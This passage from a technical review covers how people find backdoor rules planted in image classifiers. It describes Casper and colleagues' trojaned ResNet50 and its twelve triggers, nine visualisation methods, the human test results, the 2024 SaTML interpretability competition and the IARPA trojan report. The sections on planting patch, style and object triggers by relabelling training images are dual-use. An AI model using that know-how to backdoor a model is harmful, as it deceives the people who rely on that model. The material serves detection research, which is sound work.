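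Testing people on snow without dogs and dogs without snow would reveal that mistake. The experiment should also include strongly activating photographs for comparison. If people made better predictions from the generator's pictures than from these photographs, they would have learned something about the unit from the pictures that they had not learned from the photographs.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They released their data so that other researchers could develop programs that estimate how well people would predict a unit. They tried two simple measures themselves, how concentrated a unit's activation was within an image and how rarely the unit became active, but neither reliably predicted people's accuracy. In 2026, *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* still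 relied on judging pictures by eye, citing the lack of an accepted measure of how well people can interpret them.

An automated test would make it practical to compare many generators on thousands of units, but a program trained only on people's choices between very different photographs could reward the same misleading details as the original task. For the snow unit, it might score the picture with the added dog higher than a picture of snow alone.

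## Whether visualisations reveal a rule that was planted

Running a network on a new photograph shows whether someone predicted its response correctly, but not whether they were right about what it responds to. Checking that requires already knowing the rule the network follows. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore trained an ImageNet classifier to follow rules they had chosen, such as labelling an image "cicada" whenever it contains a fork. They then tested which visualisations helped people find the rules.

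A planted rule also makes it easier to separate the classifier's contribution from the generator's. Grass in a picture of a lawn mower may come from the generator, but photographs of cicadas hardly ever contain forks, so a generator trained on them is unlikely to add one by itself. A fork in a picture made for "cicada" therefore almost certainly comes from the classifier.

### Twelve rules in one network

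Security researchers call such a planted rule a trojan or backdoor, and they call the feature that activates it the trigger. Casper and colleagues planted theirs in a ResNet50 by training it for two more passes through ImageNet with a small share of the labels changed. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

For a patch rule, they pasted a small picture at a random position in about one in 3,000 images and gave those images the new label. The patch covered about 8% of the image and had blurred edges so that the network could not learn to detect a sharp border instead. For a style rule, they redrew the whole image in a texture such as jaguar fur. For a natural-object rule, they left the photographs unchanged and relabelled about one in 1,500, choosing ones in which a detector had found the object.

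| Kind of rule | Triggers and answers | How often the rule worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley → bullfrog; clownfish → albatross; green star on a wallet → orangutan; strawberry on a red wolf → goose | 92–98% |
| Style | Jaguar → vizsla (a dog); elephant skin → ice cream; jellybeans on a piggy bank → ruler; wood grain on a ladle → capuchin | 82–100% |
| Natural object | Fork → cicada; apple → bucket; sandwich → mobile phone; doughnut → spoonbill | 31–43% |

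The percentages come from new photographs containing the trigger, so they measure how often the trigger produces the planted answer, which is direct evidence about the decision rule. Four of the rules depend on two things at once. To teach the network that a green star matters only on a wallet, the researchers also added the star to images of other classes and left their labels unchanged.

The right answer is less certain for the natural objects, because the researchers know which labels they changed but not exactly what the network learned from them. Photographs of forks often contain plates and food, which may have become part of the rule. The fork rule also worked only 31% of the time.

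### Patches from pixels and from generators

Casper and colleagues compared nine methods. Four visualised units in the usual way, either the target class or the ten units in the second-to-last layer that contributed most to it. For each target, they used both the Fourier method and a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that turns each pixel's coordinates into a colour. The search changes the CPPN's weights, so using it is coupled training with a generator that has never processed a photograph.

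Three other methods made a patch to paste onto ordinary photographs x. The loss L is low when the classifier gives the target answer, and the methods differ in what they change to reduce it:

adversarial patch, minimise over p: average of L(p pasted onto x),

perturbed generator, minimise over δ: average of L(G(z; δ) pasted onto x),

fine-tuned generator, minimise over θ: average of L(G(z; θ) pasted onto x).

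Here p is the patch's pixels, δ is a change to the generator's internal activations, and θ is the generator's weights. The averages cover different photographs, positions and random transformations, and each method has its own penalties. Perturbing the activations gives one patch at a time, while fine-tuning gives a generator that can quickly draw many patches for the same target. Fine-tuning is coupled training, as in the experiments by Despraz and colleagues, but it starts from a generator that can already draw realistic images, and it can change everything that generator has learned.

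The eighth method, SNAFUE, uses patches from the perturbed generator to search 265,457 natural images. It finds the 300 whose activations in the classifier are most similar to those of the synthetic patches, and keeps the ten that best produce the target answer when pasted onto other photographs. The last method, TABOR, came from security research and was designed to recover triggers confined to one part of the image. Its developers had used it to recover triggers of a few pixels, but had difficulty with larger and more complex ones.

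The researchers made 100 pictures with each method for each rule and kept the ten with the lowest loss. This avoids choosing pictures by eye, but a low loss does not guarantee a picture of the trigger, because a patch that looks like a bullfrog also makes the classifier output "bullfrog".

### Which triggers people recognised

A thousand people took part, 100 for each of the nine methods and another 100 who saw the pictures from all of them. For each rule, participants chose which of eight features the pictures resembled, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The wrong options were similar to the right one in colour or meaning. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged here over the four rules of each kind.

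| Method | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All 12 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Fourier, inner units | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Fourier, target class | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| CPPN, inner units | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| CPPN, target class | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Perturbed generator | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
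| Fine-tuned generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

With the Fourier method, people did no better than guessing. With the CPPN pictures, which were optimised for the same target, the class logit, they scored 37%. A generator can therefore make a rule much easier to see without having learned anything from photographs. For patches, the CPPN did better than the pretrained generators. The pretrained generators did better only for natural objects, where one would expect a photographic prior to help.

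Visualising inner units worked less well than visualising the class. Casper and colleagues suggest that a trigger usually activates a pattern of several units, and that the ten pictures included many features unrelated to the trigger. The selection of units may also have missed the relevant ones, because it used ordinary validation photographs, few of which contained a fork or a sandwich. Some runs produced only grey images.

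The averages for the two pretrained-generator methods are close, but their results on single rules are not.

| Trigger | Adversarial patch | Perturbed generator | Fine-tuned generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clownfish | 54% | 93% | 10% |
| Strawberry | 49% | 10% | 69% |
| Fork | 90% | 98% | 1% |
| Apple | 1% | 61% | 96% |
| Sandwich | 3% | 99% | 100% |
| Doughnut | 6% | 61% | 86% |

Leaving out the fork would reverse their order, with 45% for the fine-tuned generator and 43% for the perturbed one, so the benchmark does not establish that either is better. Only one person in 100 chose the fork from the fine-tuned generator's pictures, far fewer than would by guessing, so the pictures must have led people to other answers. The classifier does respond to forks, because three other methods, including a plain pixel search for a patch, made them recognisable to more than 80% of people. The failure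 therefore came from the fine-tuned generator or its training. A researcher who didn't know the rule and had only that generator's pictures would have had no reason to suspect forks.

### Why the strongest rules were the hardest to find

Classifiers followed the style rules 82–100% of the time and the natural-object rules at most 43% of the time, but people found the natural objects far more often. How reliably a classifier follows a rule is evidently a poor predictor of how easily a visualisation will reveal it.

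One reason is that a style has no shape of its own, so jaguar fur can cover a car or a bird. A small patch in one corner cannot change the texture of the whole image. Wang, Mei and colleagues similarly point out that most methods for recovering triggers assume a fixed pattern in the pixels, and so miss triggers such as a change of style. They propose searching with constraints on the network's internal features instead.

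TABOR had the highest average for styles, at 27%, although its pictures looked essentially like random noise. Casper and colleagues suspect that people who have to choose pick the option the noise happens to resemble most, which is sometimes the right one. This may also explain TABOR's 47% for the strawberry patch. With only four rules of each kind, a coincidence like this can shift an average considerably.

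Showing people the pictures from all nine methods gave the highest score, but its lead over the perturbed generator was not statistically significant. The combination did not beat the best single method for any of the twelve rules. Someone who could pick the best method for each rule would have scored 72%, so useful pictures often existed, but people could not tell which ones to rely on. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* nevertheless presents the success of combinations as a finding, without mentioning that the difference was not significant.

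Casper and colleagues also gave the test to CLIP. Its average confidence in the right answer was between 6% and 21%, depending on the method. The comparison with people is not quite fair, since for most methods CLIP judged the ten pictures one at a time, whereas people could look for what the pictures had in common. Still, the results give little support for replacing people with CLIP in such tests.

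### The 2024 competition

A competition at the 2024 conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) used the same network. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, entrants had to beat the 49% that all nine methods together had scored on the same multiple-choice test. In a second challenge, they had to identify four more natural-object triggers that the organisers had planted but kept secret.

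Yun and colleagues set a new record with a fine-tuned BigGAN (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*). They penalised patches that resembled the target class, trained the generator several times and kept the most effective results. They also compared the altered network with an unaltered one. A network that has learned to label forks as "cicada" may start to confuse cicadas with other classes that look like forks, which is a clue to the trigger.

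Moore and colleagues came second with FEUD, which optimises a patch, has a model caption it, and then redraws it with a diffusion model to match the caption. Moore and Shriver published the captions, which correctly describe a green star, a clownfish and three doughnuts but are wrong for all four styles. The caption for the jaguar style describes a dog standing in grass. That rule's target class is a breed of dog, so the search probably recovered ordinary features of the class despite a penalty meant to prevent this.

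Nicolson's TextCAVs, in third place, produces words instead of pictures. It converts CLIP's encoding of a word into a direction v in the classifier's activations h, and measures how quickly the class score rises in that direction:

sensitivity = v · ∇s(h).

It then subtracts the unaltered network's sensitivity from the altered network's. Suppose the drum score's sensitivity to "drumstick" is 0.9 in both networks, and its sensitivity to "carrot" is 0.8 in the altered network and 0.1 in the unaltered one. The differences are 0 for "drumstick" and 0.7 for "carrot", so "carrot" comes first even though the altered network is more sensitive to "drumstick".

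Tagade and Rumbelow, who placed fourth, searched over pixels with very weak priors to avoid adding anything the classifier had not learned. When they maximised the logit, the class's stronger natural features tended to obscure the planted triggers. Maximising a cosine similarity instead and rewarding variety helped but did not solve the problem.

The secret triggers were a harder test in one respect, since there was no list of options.

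| Entry | Spoon → lawn mower | Carrot → drum | Chair → coho salmon | Potted plant → punching bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

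Fifteen of the 20 guesses were right. Three of the wrong guesses suggest the target instead of the trigger, since barrels and baskets are shaped like drums, and boxing gloves go with a punching bag. The entrants were experts who knew that each rule had an everyday object as its trigger, so their success doesn't show that an ordinary user would have done as well. *TextCAVs* (2024) presents the result as a sign that the method could be useful for interactive debugging, in which a person proposes words and tests them.

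The only two perfect results came from methods that compare the altered network with an unaltered one. This comparison removes everything the two networks have in common, including ordinary features of the class. A suitable network for comparison is rarely available when a classifier learns a spurious feature by itself. For example, an ordinary ImageNet classifier that associates fingers with tench has no counterpart trained on the same photographs without the fingers, and another classifier trained on the original photographs would probably learn the same association.

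### Weaker rules and open answers

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that planting a rule tends to create an unusually strong association, so finding a planted rule may be much easier than finding a real fault. Planted rules are also simpler. The correct answer for one of them is "fork", whereas a natural rule may give snow a small weight that matters only when the dog is hard to see. Some planted rules depend on both a source class and a trigger. For these, the researchers gave the patch methods photographs of the right source class and asked people to identify only the trigger, so someone could answer correctly without learning that the green star works only on wallets.

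*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) presents a later benchmark of 130 models with 18 kinds of dependence on an attribute. One model is a bird detector that responds fully only when the bird is on a beach. Each model combines an object detector with a second detector for the attribute. If the object is present without the attribute, the model lowers its score by an amount the researchers can set, so the strength of the rule is adjustable. Unlike Casper's rules, in which a trigger is enough to cause a wrong answer, these make an attribute important for the right answer.

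Li and colleagues used the benchmark to test an agent based on a language model. The agent proposes an attribute, tests it by generating and editing images, and states its conclusion in words. It then checks the conclusion on new images of the object with and without the attribute, and starts again if the scores do not differ enough. Most runs ended after two to four rounds, and the checks improved the agent's answers. When applied to existing models, the agent found that CLIP relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers. The researchers created the rules in the benchmark's models by connecting two detectors, whereas a trained classifier learns associations from photographs. Success on the benchmark is therefore weaker evidence that a method could find such an association in a trained classifier.

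### How many rules remain

Every question in the survey concerned a class with a planted rule, and every list contained the right answer. The test therefore could not measure how often people see a trigger where there is none. An auditor with an unfamiliar network would have to inspect all 1,000 classes. If the auditor saw a false trigger in 5% of the classes without a planted rule, they would have about 49 false leads alongside the 16 real ones. To find rules like the green star on the wallet, they would have to search 999,000 pairs of source and target classes.

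Finding some rules also does not indicate how many are left. Anyone who had identified all twelve published triggers would still have missed the four secret ones in the same network. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem with removing trojans in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a programme run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Searching backwards from the answer to the trigger was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, particularly for larger models, but even after treating a network for a known trojan, defenders could not be certain that it was clean. Reese and colleagues also found that networks often develop "natural" trojans by learning shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass. Nobody has a list of these, and the report found that attackers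 can potentially exploit them in the same way as planted trojans.
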